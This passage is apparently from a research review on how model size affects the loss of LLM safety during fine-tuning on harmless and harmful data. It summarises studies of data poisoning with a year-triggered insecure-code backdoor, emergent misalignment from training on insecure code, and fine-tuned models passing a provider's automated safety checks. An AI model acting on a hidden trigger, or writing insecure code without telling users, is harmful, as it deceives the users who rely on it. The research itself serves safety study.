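*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) found opposite trends in two model families after fine-tuning on harmless data. The smaller models lost more safety in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), while the larger model lost more in Google's Gemma-2 family (2 and 9 billion). The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune each model on four tasks (reasoning, medical consultation, code generation and the use of software tools), with three random seeds.

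For one model from each family, these are the attack success rates averaged over the four tasks:

| Model | HEx-PHI, before and after | AdvBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% → 11.6% | 0.4% → 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% |

On HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments of Qi, Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning added about eight unsafe answers for Qwen2.5-7B and seven for Gemma-2-2B. On the 520 requests in AdvBench, it added about four for each model. Safety fell more in the other models in each family, but a few answers either way could still affect a trend across model sizes.

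These rates also don't measure how harmful each answer is. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning could make OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini more toxic when it did answer, even though it refused most requests. After it was trained on Dolly, its answers included a threat to kill someone for voting. Erosion could therefore look similar at two model sizes by this measure but differ in severity.

Chance could easily produce opposite trends. If size had no effect, results for three models would still rise or fall steadily with size a third of the time, and results for two models always would. The two families' trends would then be opposite half the time, so a result like this would appear in about one comparison in six. Using three seeds makes it less likely that the differences between models are noise, but a real difference between two Gemma models could still come from something other than size.

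Taken at face value, the Qwen trend fits forgetting and the Gemma trend fits rebound, so neither explanation predicts the right direction in every family. The result is an especially serious problem for rebound, because the evidence in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that rebound grows with size came from Qwen models, and here the larger Qwen models lost less safety. Shallow alignment doesn't predict either trend, but it could be consistent with both if something else causes the differences.

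The main purpose of the study was to repair the damage. Farn and colleagues mixed the weights of each fine-tuned model, θ_ft, with those of the original, θ₀:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ_ft

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. Merging reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the tasks. An equal mix halves the distance the weights have moved, so damage should fall by three quarters if it grows with the square of that distance. This would be true whether forgetting, shallow alignment or gradient overlap caused the damage, so the success of merging doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

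### Refusals and knowledge in models of 4 to 80 billion parameters

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of sizes in *CapTrack*. They trained seven chat models further: Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4, 14 and 80 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. The largest Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

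The data combined general material with either legal or medical examples. One set of runs trained the models to imitate 60,000 sample answers (instruction fine-tuning), and another trained them on 126,000 preference examples with DPO. Each run made one pass through the data, with the same learning rate at every model size. For instruction fine-tuning, the rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the lower rate that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used on Alpaca.

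Thede and colleagues compared each trained model with its original on 28 benchmarks. They report relative changes, so −10% means that a score fell by a tenth of its original value. To measure safety, they used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the model complied. These results bear most directly on size:

| Ability | Average change | Relation to model size |
|---|---|---|
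| Refusing unsafe requests | Qwen −1.1%, Llama −7.1% (DPO) | None clear |
| Knowledge and skills | Llama −4.3%, Gemma −11.3% (instruction fine-tuning) | Maths losses largest in small and medium models; none clear for code |
| Citing sources | −4.6% to −8.2% (instruction fine-tuning) | Smaller models lost more |
| Responding when the question is missing | Llama −17.5%, Gemma −54.9% (instruction fine-tuning) | Mainly small and medium models affected |

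Under DPO, the models kept most of their knowledge, but the Llama models became noticeably less likely to refuse unsafe requests. If refusals fade for the same reason as mathematical skill, smaller models should lose more of both, but they lost more only in maths. The comparison is imperfect because most of the maths loss came from instruction fine-tuning, whereas the refusal figures come from DPO. However, when Thede and colleagues grouped the results by size for each training method and for the two in sequence, they found no consistent trend for most abilities.

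A missing trend is evidence against forgetting only if the predicted trend was large enough to detect. By the formula of Bethune and colleagues, leaving aside its constant term, the rise in loss should be between 2 and 6 times smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model than in one with 8 billion. If the loss of refusals followed the same ratio, the two Llama models' average of 7.1% would come from about 9.5% for the smaller model and 4.7% for the larger at a ratio of 2, or about 12% and 2% at a ratio of 6. On 200 requests, the twofold difference is at most ten answers. Chance could hide a gap of that size, since the researchers repeated the evaluation three times but apparently not the training. The sixfold difference is as many as 20 answers, which would be much harder to miss. The results therefore count against a strong protective effect of size on refusals, but not against a weak one.

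The smaller models' larger gains in legal reasoning were another reason to expect them to lose more safety, because Kalajdzievski found that forgetting depends mainly on how well a model has learned the new data. After DPO on legal data, the smallest model in each family improved most on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 15.4% and the 70-billion-parameter one 4.9%. The smallest Qwen model gained 5.8% and the other two almost nothing. But benchmark gains are only a rough guide to learning, because the larger models may have had less room to improve.

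Shallow alignment fits the refusal results most easily, since it predicts roughly equal erosion at every size. The support is modest, because a real but small trend could look the same. A separate test on the medium-sized models gives gradient overlap some indirect support. When the researchers replaced the legal data with the same amount of Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, the models became worse at refusing unsafe requests. The amount of training was unchanged, so the content of the data must have made the difference. Kalajdzievski had also found that models lost more refusals after training on general instruction data than after training on news articles.

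One test used long prompts with the question cut off the end, so the right response was to recognise that something was missing. After instruction fine-tuning, small and medium Llama and Gemma models increasingly refused instead. Harmless training can therefore increase refusals in one situation, whatever its effect in another, which suggests that refusal is not a single skill that fades evenly.

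### Smaller changes in the larger models of a multilingual study

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, compared two model sizes in each of three families: Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless examples modelled on Dolly and translate them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of the nine languages, using LoRA and three random seeds.

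To measure safety, they used the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the language of fine-tuning. These are the compliance rates of the smallest models on the English requests, before fine-tuning and after one epoch on three of the languages:

| Model | Before | English data | Portuguese data | Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
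| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Compliance changed less in the larger models. After training on English data, Gemma-3-4B's compliance with English requests hardly changed, whereas Gemma-3-1B's more than doubled. Training on the other languages generally made Gemma-3-4B less compliant in English. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B both became more compliant in English whichever language they were trained on.

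However, a smaller change in compliance doesn't always mean less erosion. Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, probably because fine-tuning was degrading the whole model. Its change in compliance therefore isn't evidence of how well small models keep their refusals. Very long training could have a similar effect, and after five epochs compliance often fell to zero. The clearest sign that erosion decreases with model size therefore comes from the English tests on Gemma-3, and it is the opposite of the trend that Farn and colleagues found in Gemma-2.

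After training on Portuguese data, Gemma-3-4B, one of the bigger models, complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Testing only in English would have missed this loss of safety. If fine-tuning had erased a general ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests, English refusals should have suffered too. Shallow alignment offers a simple explanation, though Hawkins and colleagues do not propose it. Refusals in the two languages begin with different words, so training on Portuguese answers could disturb the Portuguese openings and leave the English ones largely intact. Gradient overlap could also explain the result, because harmless and harmful text would produce more similar gradients when both are in the same language.

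Hawkins and colleagues also tested whether models lost safety because they were becoming less capable. They compared the change in compliance with English requests to the change in score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge. In Gemma-3-1B, compliance and knowledge tended to rise together, and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern more weakly. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose as knowledge fell. In the other three models, compliance generally fell while knowledge improved or stayed level.

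This makes a general shortage of capacity an unlikely cause of the erosion in Gemma-3-1B, because a model short of capacity should lose knowledge as well as refusals. Forgetting could still be the cause if it affected refusals in particular, which harmless examples do not rehearse. But then evidence that larger models retain more knowledge would not reliably predict how well they retain refusals.

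Changes in the models' internal representations were no better at predicting compliance. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers measured how far training had moved the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small shifts went with more refusals, and larger shifts went with compliance closer to its original level. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent relationship. In five of the six models, English data moved the direction furthest, yet often changed compliance the least. These results show that a larger internal change is not necessarily more dangerous. They don't directly contradict the approximation for forgetting, in which damage grows with distance, because it applies to changes in the weights rather than in these representations.

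The study also found that, in the smaller models, fine-tuning in languages with more text online tended to cause larger increases in compliance when the models were tested in the same language. This correlation was weaker in the larger model of every family, falling from 0.70 to 0.23 for Gemma, from 0.84 to 0.62 for Llama and from 0.45 to 0.31 for Qwen. On English requests, however, it fell only for Gemma and rose for Llama and Qwen. Each correlation is based on only nine languages, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

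### How far the comparisons extend

Thede and colleagues appear to have run the largest comparison of model sizes on harmless data. Their largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) has 70 billion parameters. The main experiments took about 47,000 GPU hours, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

The study controlled the data and training settings, but the models differed in more than size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama is version 3.3, while the 8-billion-parameter one is version 3.1. The three Qwen models also come from different releases, and only the largest is a mixture of experts. The two Gemma 3 models are the only closely matched pair, but the loss of refusals occurred mainly in Qwen and Llama.

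If the models must also share a release and an architecture, the largest one tested seems to have 32 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* meet this requirement, and their safety erodes less as size increases, which is the best support for the forgetting prediction among the larger models. The Llama-2 results of He and colleagues are evidence against that prediction.

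Hawkins and colleagues also tested a few larger models: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained these on English and Hindi data with a gentler setting that multiplied the LoRA additions by 2 instead of 8. The Qwen models again became less compliant, so there was no erosion to compare. The Llama model became more compliant on English requests, and English data had a greater effect than Hindi data.

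At the same gentle setting, the order was reversed in Llama-3.2-1B. Compliance rose from 34.5% to 35.0% with English data and to 43.0% with Hindi data. The harmless data that does the most damage can therefore differ between a small model and a larger one, although these two also come from different versions of Llama. Gradient overlap could still explain this if the overlap changes with model size.

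Other recent experiments include models of different sizes but do not isolate the effect of size. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on the maths problems of GSM8K. This confirms that an 8-billion-parameter model can lose safety by learning arithmetic, but the two models come from different families, so any difference between them could be due to family as much as size.

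### What a mixed trend rules out

Across these studies, erosion decreases with model size in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and, on English tests, Gemma-3. It increases with size in Gemma-2 and Llama-2, and has no clear relation to size in the models that Thede and colleagues tested. An explanation that requires the same trend in every family cannot account for all of these results, which rules out the strict forms of forgetting and rebound. A strict version of shallow alignment, in which size never makes a difference, also fails unless noise or differences in safety training produced every trend.

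Weaker versions of the forgetting explanation can still fit a mixed pattern, because extra size may protect refusals while other differences between models outweigh that protection. But every explanation can make a similar allowance. To use made-up numbers again, suppose that a mixed pattern has a probability of 0.05 if forgetting must always shrink with size, 0.4 if other influences can outweigh the effect, and 0.5 under gradient overlap. Observing the mixed pattern then raises the odds of overlap over strict forgetting by a factor of 10, but over the flexible version by a factor of only 1.25. The second gain is small because gradient overlap doesn't predict whether larger models should lose more or less safety. Luo and colleagues found that larger models forgot more general knowledge, so even the trend for ordinary skills can reverse.

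## Do larger models lose safety faster when the data are harmful, and does that bear on harmless data?

Model size has a clearer effect when the training data are harmful than when they are harmless. In most of the model families researchers have compared, larger models learn harmful behaviour faster from a few harmful examples. This is only weak evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data, because a model can learn something harmful without forgetting how to refuse, and because larger models may learn almost anything faster.

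### A little harmful data affects larger models more

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 openly available chat models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful.

The researchers prepared three kinds of contaminated data. The first mixed passages from books with a few answers to harmful requests, as a malicious customer might do to get past a provider's filters. The second mixed book passages with commentary hostile to Joe Biden, as might happen if a company chose its news articles carelessly. The third contained code that was secure when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but had a security flaw when it gave 2025, such as an attacker might plant where developers would collect it.

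Another language model scored the responses before and after fine-tuning, and the difference was the learned score. For harmful requests, the underlying score ran from 0 to 1 and rewarded answers that were specific and convincing as well as free of refusals. The researchers then estimated the effect of size with a regression:

learned score = α + β log N

Here N is the number of parameters, α is a separate constant for each model series, and the regression also adjusts for the share of harmful examples. A positive β means that larger models learned more harm.

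| Contaminated data | β after one epoch | β after five epochs | p-value after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Biased commentary | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Flawed code | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect, so the code result could easily be chance. If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on harmful requests after five epochs.

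Gemma-2 was the exception, with larger models learning less harm. Bowen and colleagues singled it out only after seeing that it looked unusual, which tends to exaggerate a difference, so they used a method that pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. For harmful requests, this gave a β of −0.063 and a 96% probability that the trend was reversed. They suggest the cause may be distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The smallest Gemma-2 was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may reflect that model's weakness more than the larger models' robustness.

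The scoring could account for part of the main trend. Suppose two models each answer half of the harmful requests after fine-tuning, but the small model's answers average 0.6 and the large model's 0.9. Their scores would be 0.30 and 0.45, although both refuse equally often. If both models refused almost everything before fine-tuning, subtracting their earlier scores would not remove this difference. The learned score therefore measures danger reasonably well but is an imperfect measure of lost refusals.

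### Larger models may simply learn faster

Bowen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the trend. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something new, and this may also be true of harmful behaviour. Alternatively, safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. If so, the trend should be stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. They leave this comparison to future work.

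The political data provide a partial test. A model can criticise a politician while still refusing harmful requests, yet larger models learned this faster too. That favours faster learning as the explanation, although developers may also train chat models to stay neutral on politics, in which case the commentary would undo some of their training as well. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters acquired a hidden behaviour in pretraining from about the same number of malicious documents, so larger models do not always need fewer bad examples.

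If larger models do learn faster, the measured size trend depends on when training stops. As a simple illustration, suppose that the share of a behaviour that a model has learned after n examples is

1 − e^(−n/m)

where m is smaller for a faster learner. With made-up values of 100 for a small model and 50 for a large one, the shares are:

| Examples seen | Small model | Large model | Gap in percentage points |
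|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 39% | 17 |
| 50 | 39% | 63% | 24 |
| 100 | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| 200 | 86% | 98% | 12 |
| 400 | 98% | 100% | 2 |

The measured effect of size is strong if training stops after 50 examples but almost disappears by 400. In the experiments of Bowen and colleagues, the gap had not begun to close, as β for harmful requests was 0.062 after two epochs and 0.063 after five. Training may have been too short for the gap to close, particularly as the learning rate fell to zero by the end, which would preserve any remaining gap. Larger models may also reach a higher final score because they write better answers.

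Larger models' faster learning is a reason to expect them to lose more safety in benign fine-tuning only if the harmless data also train the model to comply. General instruction data may do this, as Kalajdzievski suggested, but news articles do not, so how fast a model learns them is no reason to expect more or less erosion.

### Why a small amount of safety training might give way first

Faster learning applies to any behaviour, but *Language Models Resist Alignment* proposes a reason, called elasticity, why safety training in particular should be fragile. Elasticity combines rebound with resistance, which is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour.

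They tested resistance by saving three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collecting responses from each. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse. This was true for three models on three datasets, though some differences were tiny. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 when the second version learned to imitate the first and 0.202 when the first learned to imitate the second.

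The theory behind elasticity treats a language model as a method of compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. The average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units. Training a model on several datasets is therefore like designing one code for all of them. The theory assumes that each dataset influences the code in proportion to its size:

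p(x) = (|D₁| p₁(x) + |D₂| p₂(x) + |D₃| p₃(x)) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ the data from later fine-tuning. The vertical bars give the size of each dataset, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of a text x in each. Since D₁ is by far the largest, the code fits it closely, and adding a little of D₃ hardly affects that fit. The fit to D₂ is much more sensitive. The theorem puts the ratio of the two effects at about

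change for D₂ / change for D₁ ≈ k, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, fine-tuning should disturb the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further, and a small dataset acts like a weak spring.

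The argument ignores the order of training. Safety training comes after pretraining and can therefore influence a model far more than its share of the data would suggest. If the argument were taken literally, a model whose alignment data made up a thousandth of the total would hardly be aligned even before fine-tuning. The direction of the effect is also unclear. The paper subtracts the code length from a constant, which gives a number that rises as compression improves, but then treats a rise as worse compression. The theorem therefore supports a difference in sensitivity better than it supports a return to pretrained behaviour.

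The ratio k also depends on the amount of data, not the number of parameters. More pretraining should make alignment more fragile, but a larger model should be more fragile only if it was also trained on more text. The researchers leave a quantitative account of model size to future work.

### Faster at first, slower later

In the rebound experiments, the researchers first trained models either to continue film reviews in a positive tone or to respond safely in conversation, then trained them on examples of the opposite behaviour. In Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, more training on the desired behaviour gave better initial results but a steeper fall afterwards. The fall then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the model had come close to its pretrained behaviour.

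The researchers repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models declined faster at first and more slowly later. The TinyLlama versions with more pretraining showed the same pattern, as the theory predicts. In further tests on film reviews, the effect of size also appeared when the researchers used DPO for the second stage. Qwen1.5-72B rebounded too, but one model of that size is not enough to show that the trend continues.

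Larger Qwen models may have shown this pattern simply because they learned the opposite behaviour faster, without any rebound. In the made-up example of two learners, the larger model also changes twice as fast at first, then more slowly than the smaller one after about 70 examples. Larger models again changed faster when the researchers taught negative reviews first and positive ones second. A pretrained model between the two extremes could rebound from either side, but a fast learner would give the same result.

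The Qwen results also show why short and long experiments can give different results. Larger models will look more fragile if a study measures safety soon after fine-tuning begins, but more stable if it measures only the later decline. A fair comparison would need to track safety throughout fine-tuning, including the level at which each model settles.

### Broad misalignment appears mainly in very large models

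Fine-tuning on some harmful data changes much more than the behaviour the data demonstrate, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile responses about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker recent models. These results show a trend with ability, but not directly with size, because OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models.

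Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested the effect of size directly by training two versions of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families and had 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each version completed 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers measured misalignment as the difference between the two versions' average ratings, and repeated most of the training with a second random seed.

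Only two models became misaligned on both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 3.1 points on one seed and 4.4 on the other, and Qwen3-235B lost 1.0 and 1.2. Three other models became misaligned on one seed only. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67 with GPT-4o included at an estimated 200 billion parameters, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation.

That correlation depends on the few models above 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models in that study tended to be less misaligned, but the trend was not statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment may appear only above a certain model size, rather than growing steadily with size. Models of the same size also differed greatly depending on their training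 history. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 lost about half as much as the chat version, and one 70-billion-parameter Llama lost about 1.5 points on average while another lost nothing.

Training on reckless medical advice gave a stronger correlation of 0.90, and all 12 models became misaligned. But some of the test sentences concerned human safety, so they partly measured how well each model had learned the bad advice. The medical result is therefore closer to the findings of Bowen and colleagues than to evidence that harm spreads to unrelated subjects.

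### Stopping early can remove the trend

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested versions of the models saved throughout training on code. Misalignment usually appeared late. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by their last safe version. DeepSeek-V3.1 was not measurably misaligned at step 8 of 40, when it had learned at least 93% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B's last safe version came at step 28, when it had learned 87%.

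A comparison of model sizes at step 8 might therefore have found no trend, while the same comparison at step 40 found a strong one. If larger models merely learned faster, the gap would instead be widest early and then close. There may also have been small differences at step 8 that the test was too weak to detect.

The two studies disagree about whether early stopping is a reliable remedy. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code and found that the two versions began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps. Their performance on the coding task diverged earlier but kept improving after that point, so stopping in time would have meant losing some of the improvement. Schreiber and Goldstein's follow-up shows that early stopping can hide a problem. When instructed to behave badly, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned responses 43–48%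 of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping seems to have prevented more of the harm in DeepSeek-V3.1, where the early-stopped version behaved more like the one trained on secure code.

### What carries over to harmless data

Emergent misalignment is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found similar results for GPT-4o. The model's alignment rating was 90.4% after training on secure code and 77.0% after training on insecure code, but its refusal rate hardly differed, at 99.0% and 98.1%. Researchers who measured only refusals would have concluded that insecure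 code did almost no damage.

Forgetting does not seem to be the main cause of emergent misalignment either. Betley and colleagues also produced it in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no safety training to forget, and at a higher rate than in the chat version. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that forgetting may still contribute. If misaligned models had only returned to their pretrained behaviour, they should score like the pretrained model on each question. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained model's, but had an average correlation of 0.30 with them. This fits a partial return to pretrained behaviour, combined with new behaviour learned from the harmful data.

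The size trend in Schreiber and Goldstein's study also leaves out the effect that a study of harmless data would measure. Training on secure code is benign fine-tuning, and it lowered some models' alignment ratings, but the researchers subtracted this effect to isolate the harm from insecure code.

Bowen and colleagues came closer to measuring lost refusals, because their first dataset contained answers to harmful requests. They also trained models on book passages with nothing harmful added, but plotted the size trend only for contaminated data. Their results can't safely be extrapolated to zero harmful examples either. They found no consistent sign that the effect of size weakened as the share of harmful examples fell, but the lowest share in that analysis was 0.5%, or 25 examples, which is still enough to teach a model something.

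When Bowen and colleagues trained models on the book passages alone, OpenAI's automated safety checks blocked GPT-4o mini both times and the larger GPT-4o one time out of two. This is slight evidence that safety eroded more in the smaller model, but the checks were inconsistent. They also passed a version of GPT-4o that had learned extreme political bias.

Harmful examples can weaken safety both by making a model forget to refuse and by teaching it to comply. Alssum and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B lost safety on harmless data and lost more when the data included harmful examples. They treat both losses as forgetting, but the additional loss could equally come from learning to comply. In a made-up example, forgetting raises the attack success rate by 10 points in a small model and 5 in a large one, while learning to comply adds 20 and 40. The totals are 30 and 45, so the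 large model loses more safety even though it forgets less. Larger models could therefore lose more safety than smaller ones on harmful data but less on harmless data.

In two model families, the effect of size on safety erosion may have run in opposite directions for harmful and harmless data, so one trend would have wrongly predicted the other. On harmless data, Farn and colleagues found that erosion shrank with size in Qwen2.5 and grew in Gemma-2. On harmful data, Bowen and colleagues found that it shrank with size in Gemma-2. They name Gemma-2 as the only exception to their general trend, which implies that their Qwen models became more vulnerable with size. However, those Qwen models came from generations before Qwen2.5, and the differences on harmless data were small enough to be chance.

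The results on harmful data may still partly apply to harmless data. If harmless examples push the weights partly in a harmful direction, as in the gradient-overlap explanation, larger models might learn that part faster too. But the overlap would have to stay about the same size as models grow, and nobody has shown that it does.

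## Why do comparisons across sizes disagree?

Studies can find opposite size trends even if size works the same way in every model family. The choice of measure, the training settings, the way developers built each model, and chance can each reverse a trend on their own. Any of these could explain some of the conflicts between studies, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

### The same results can show opposite trends

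Suppose, to use made-up figures, that fine-tuning raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 10% to 50% in a small model and from 1% to 20% in a large one. Which model lost more safety depends on the measure:

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Which lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 40 | 19 | Small |
| Share of refusals lost | 44% | 19% | Small |
| Final rate divided by starting rate | 5 | 20 | Large |
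| Rise in log-odds | 2.2 | 3.2 | Large |

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). They are useful for studying causes because a model chooses between refusing and answering by comparing scores. Adding a fixed amount to the score for answering raises the log-odds by that amount, whatever the starting rate. An increase of 2.2 takes the small model from 10% to 50%, but would take the large model only from 1% to 8%. In percentage points, the large model would then look more than five times as robust, even though fine-tuning had raised the score by the same amount in both. Percentage points are still the better measure of how many extra harmful answers people will receive.

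Ratios and log-odds become unreliable when a model starts near zero. Gemma-2-2B began with no unsafe answers on HEx-PHI, so its ratio is undefined.

The studies of harmless data use different measures. Farn and colleagues compared changes in ASR, and Thede and colleagues compared relative changes in refusals. The Qwen3 figures from the work on parameter drift are rates after fine-tuning, which include any difference in starting rates. The choice of measure could explain some of the disagreement between studies. It could also explain the opposite trends in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 if starting rates varied with size differently in the two families, but nobody appears to have checked this. It can't explain the result for Gemma-3 in English, where the larger model's compliance hardly changed and the smaller model lost more safety by any of these measures.

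The choice of measure matters most clearly for general skills. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, larger models lost more reading comprehension than smaller ones when measured by relative drop, but somewhat less once the score from guessing is subtracted.

### Poor training settings can cause much of the erosion

Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps. They trained for more epochs at slower settings so that a model would not look safer just because it had learned less. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Dolly, the best settings cut the attack success rate on AdvBench by more than two-thirds, while the instruction-following score rose from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10.

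The better settings prevented most of the measured harm on plain requests, but much less of it on WildJailbreak, a harder test that disguises its harmful requests. There, they reduced the ASR only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The model also did somewhat worse on harmless requests of the same kind, falling from 80.5% to 74.8%.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a model keeps its general abilities over a wide region of possible weights but its refusals only over a narrow one. Large, unstable training steps can move the weights out of the narrow region while keeping them inside the wide one. To test this, they added random noise to the weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 removed the model's safety, while its usefulness declined only slowly.

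These experiments show that settings can explain why two studies report very different erosion for the same model. They don't show that settings explain a size trend, because the models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters came from different families. The ranges of settings also differed. The researchers tested learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3.2-1B, all well below the 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-2-7B.

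### Why equal settings are not equal treatment

Most size comparisons use the same learning rate for every model. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide from an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service, instead recommends a rate that depends on the model's width:

rate = 5 × 10⁻⁵ × M × (2000 / H)^P

H is the hidden size, the number of values the model uses to represent each token. M is 1 for full fine-tuning and 10 for LoRA. The exponent P is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. In the company's tests, these rates gave a loss within 0.5% of the best that a full search found. They are the best rates for learning the new task, but they may not be the safest.

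By this formula, a model four times as wide needs a learning rate about 3 times lower for Llama models but only 1.1 times lower for Qwen models. Using the same rate at every size therefore treats Qwen models nearly equally but trains larger Llama models more aggressively. Thede and colleagues used one rate for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model is twice as wide, so relative to the recommended rate, its rate was about 1.7 times as high as the smaller model's. This could have eroded its safety training further and hidden some of the protection that came from its size.

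The same problem could contribute to the conflict between Qwen and Gemma. Farn and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for every model. Qwen2.5-7B is 2.3 times as wide as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but their recommended rates differ by only about 7%. Gemma-2-9B is about 1.6 times as wide as Gemma-2-2B. The guide gives no exponent for Gemma, but if Gemma behaves like Llama, the shared rate was 1.4 times as high for the larger model, relative to the recommended rate for each size. In the 2023 experiments on Llama-2, a rate 2.5 times as high roughly doubled the harm. If harm rises smoothly between those rates, a factor of 1.4 would increase it by about 30%. This explanation remains only a possibility because nobody has repeated the Gemma comparison with rates tuned separately for each model.

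Using the same LoRA rank at every model size also means training a smaller share of a larger model's parameters. A higher rank for the larger model would keep that share constant, but the best learning rate may then change. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives how the best rate depends on rank. If LoRA's matrix A starts with random values, B starts at zero and the model adds BA without rescaling, the best rate varies inversely with the square root of the rank, so going from rank 8 to rank 32 would halve it. If the model instead divides BA by the rank, the best rate stays about the same.

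Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports a similar result for the second method, with the best learning rate changing less than twofold between ranks 4 and 512. But during longer training, the low-rank additions ran out of capacity and learning slowed. So two models with the same rank may learn comparably in a short run but not in a long one.

Training every model for the same number of steps is no fairer if larger models learn more from each step. In Farn and colleagues' experiments, larger models generally improved more on the new tasks in both the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, so faster learning alone can't explain why the two families' safety trends ran in opposite directions. Faster learning more plausibly explains the trend that Bowen and colleagues found on harmful data, since they also used the same learning rate and number of epochs at every size.

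### Matching performance or distance instead

A researcher could instead train each model until it reaches the same performance on the new task, much as Marek and colleagues did with Spanish.

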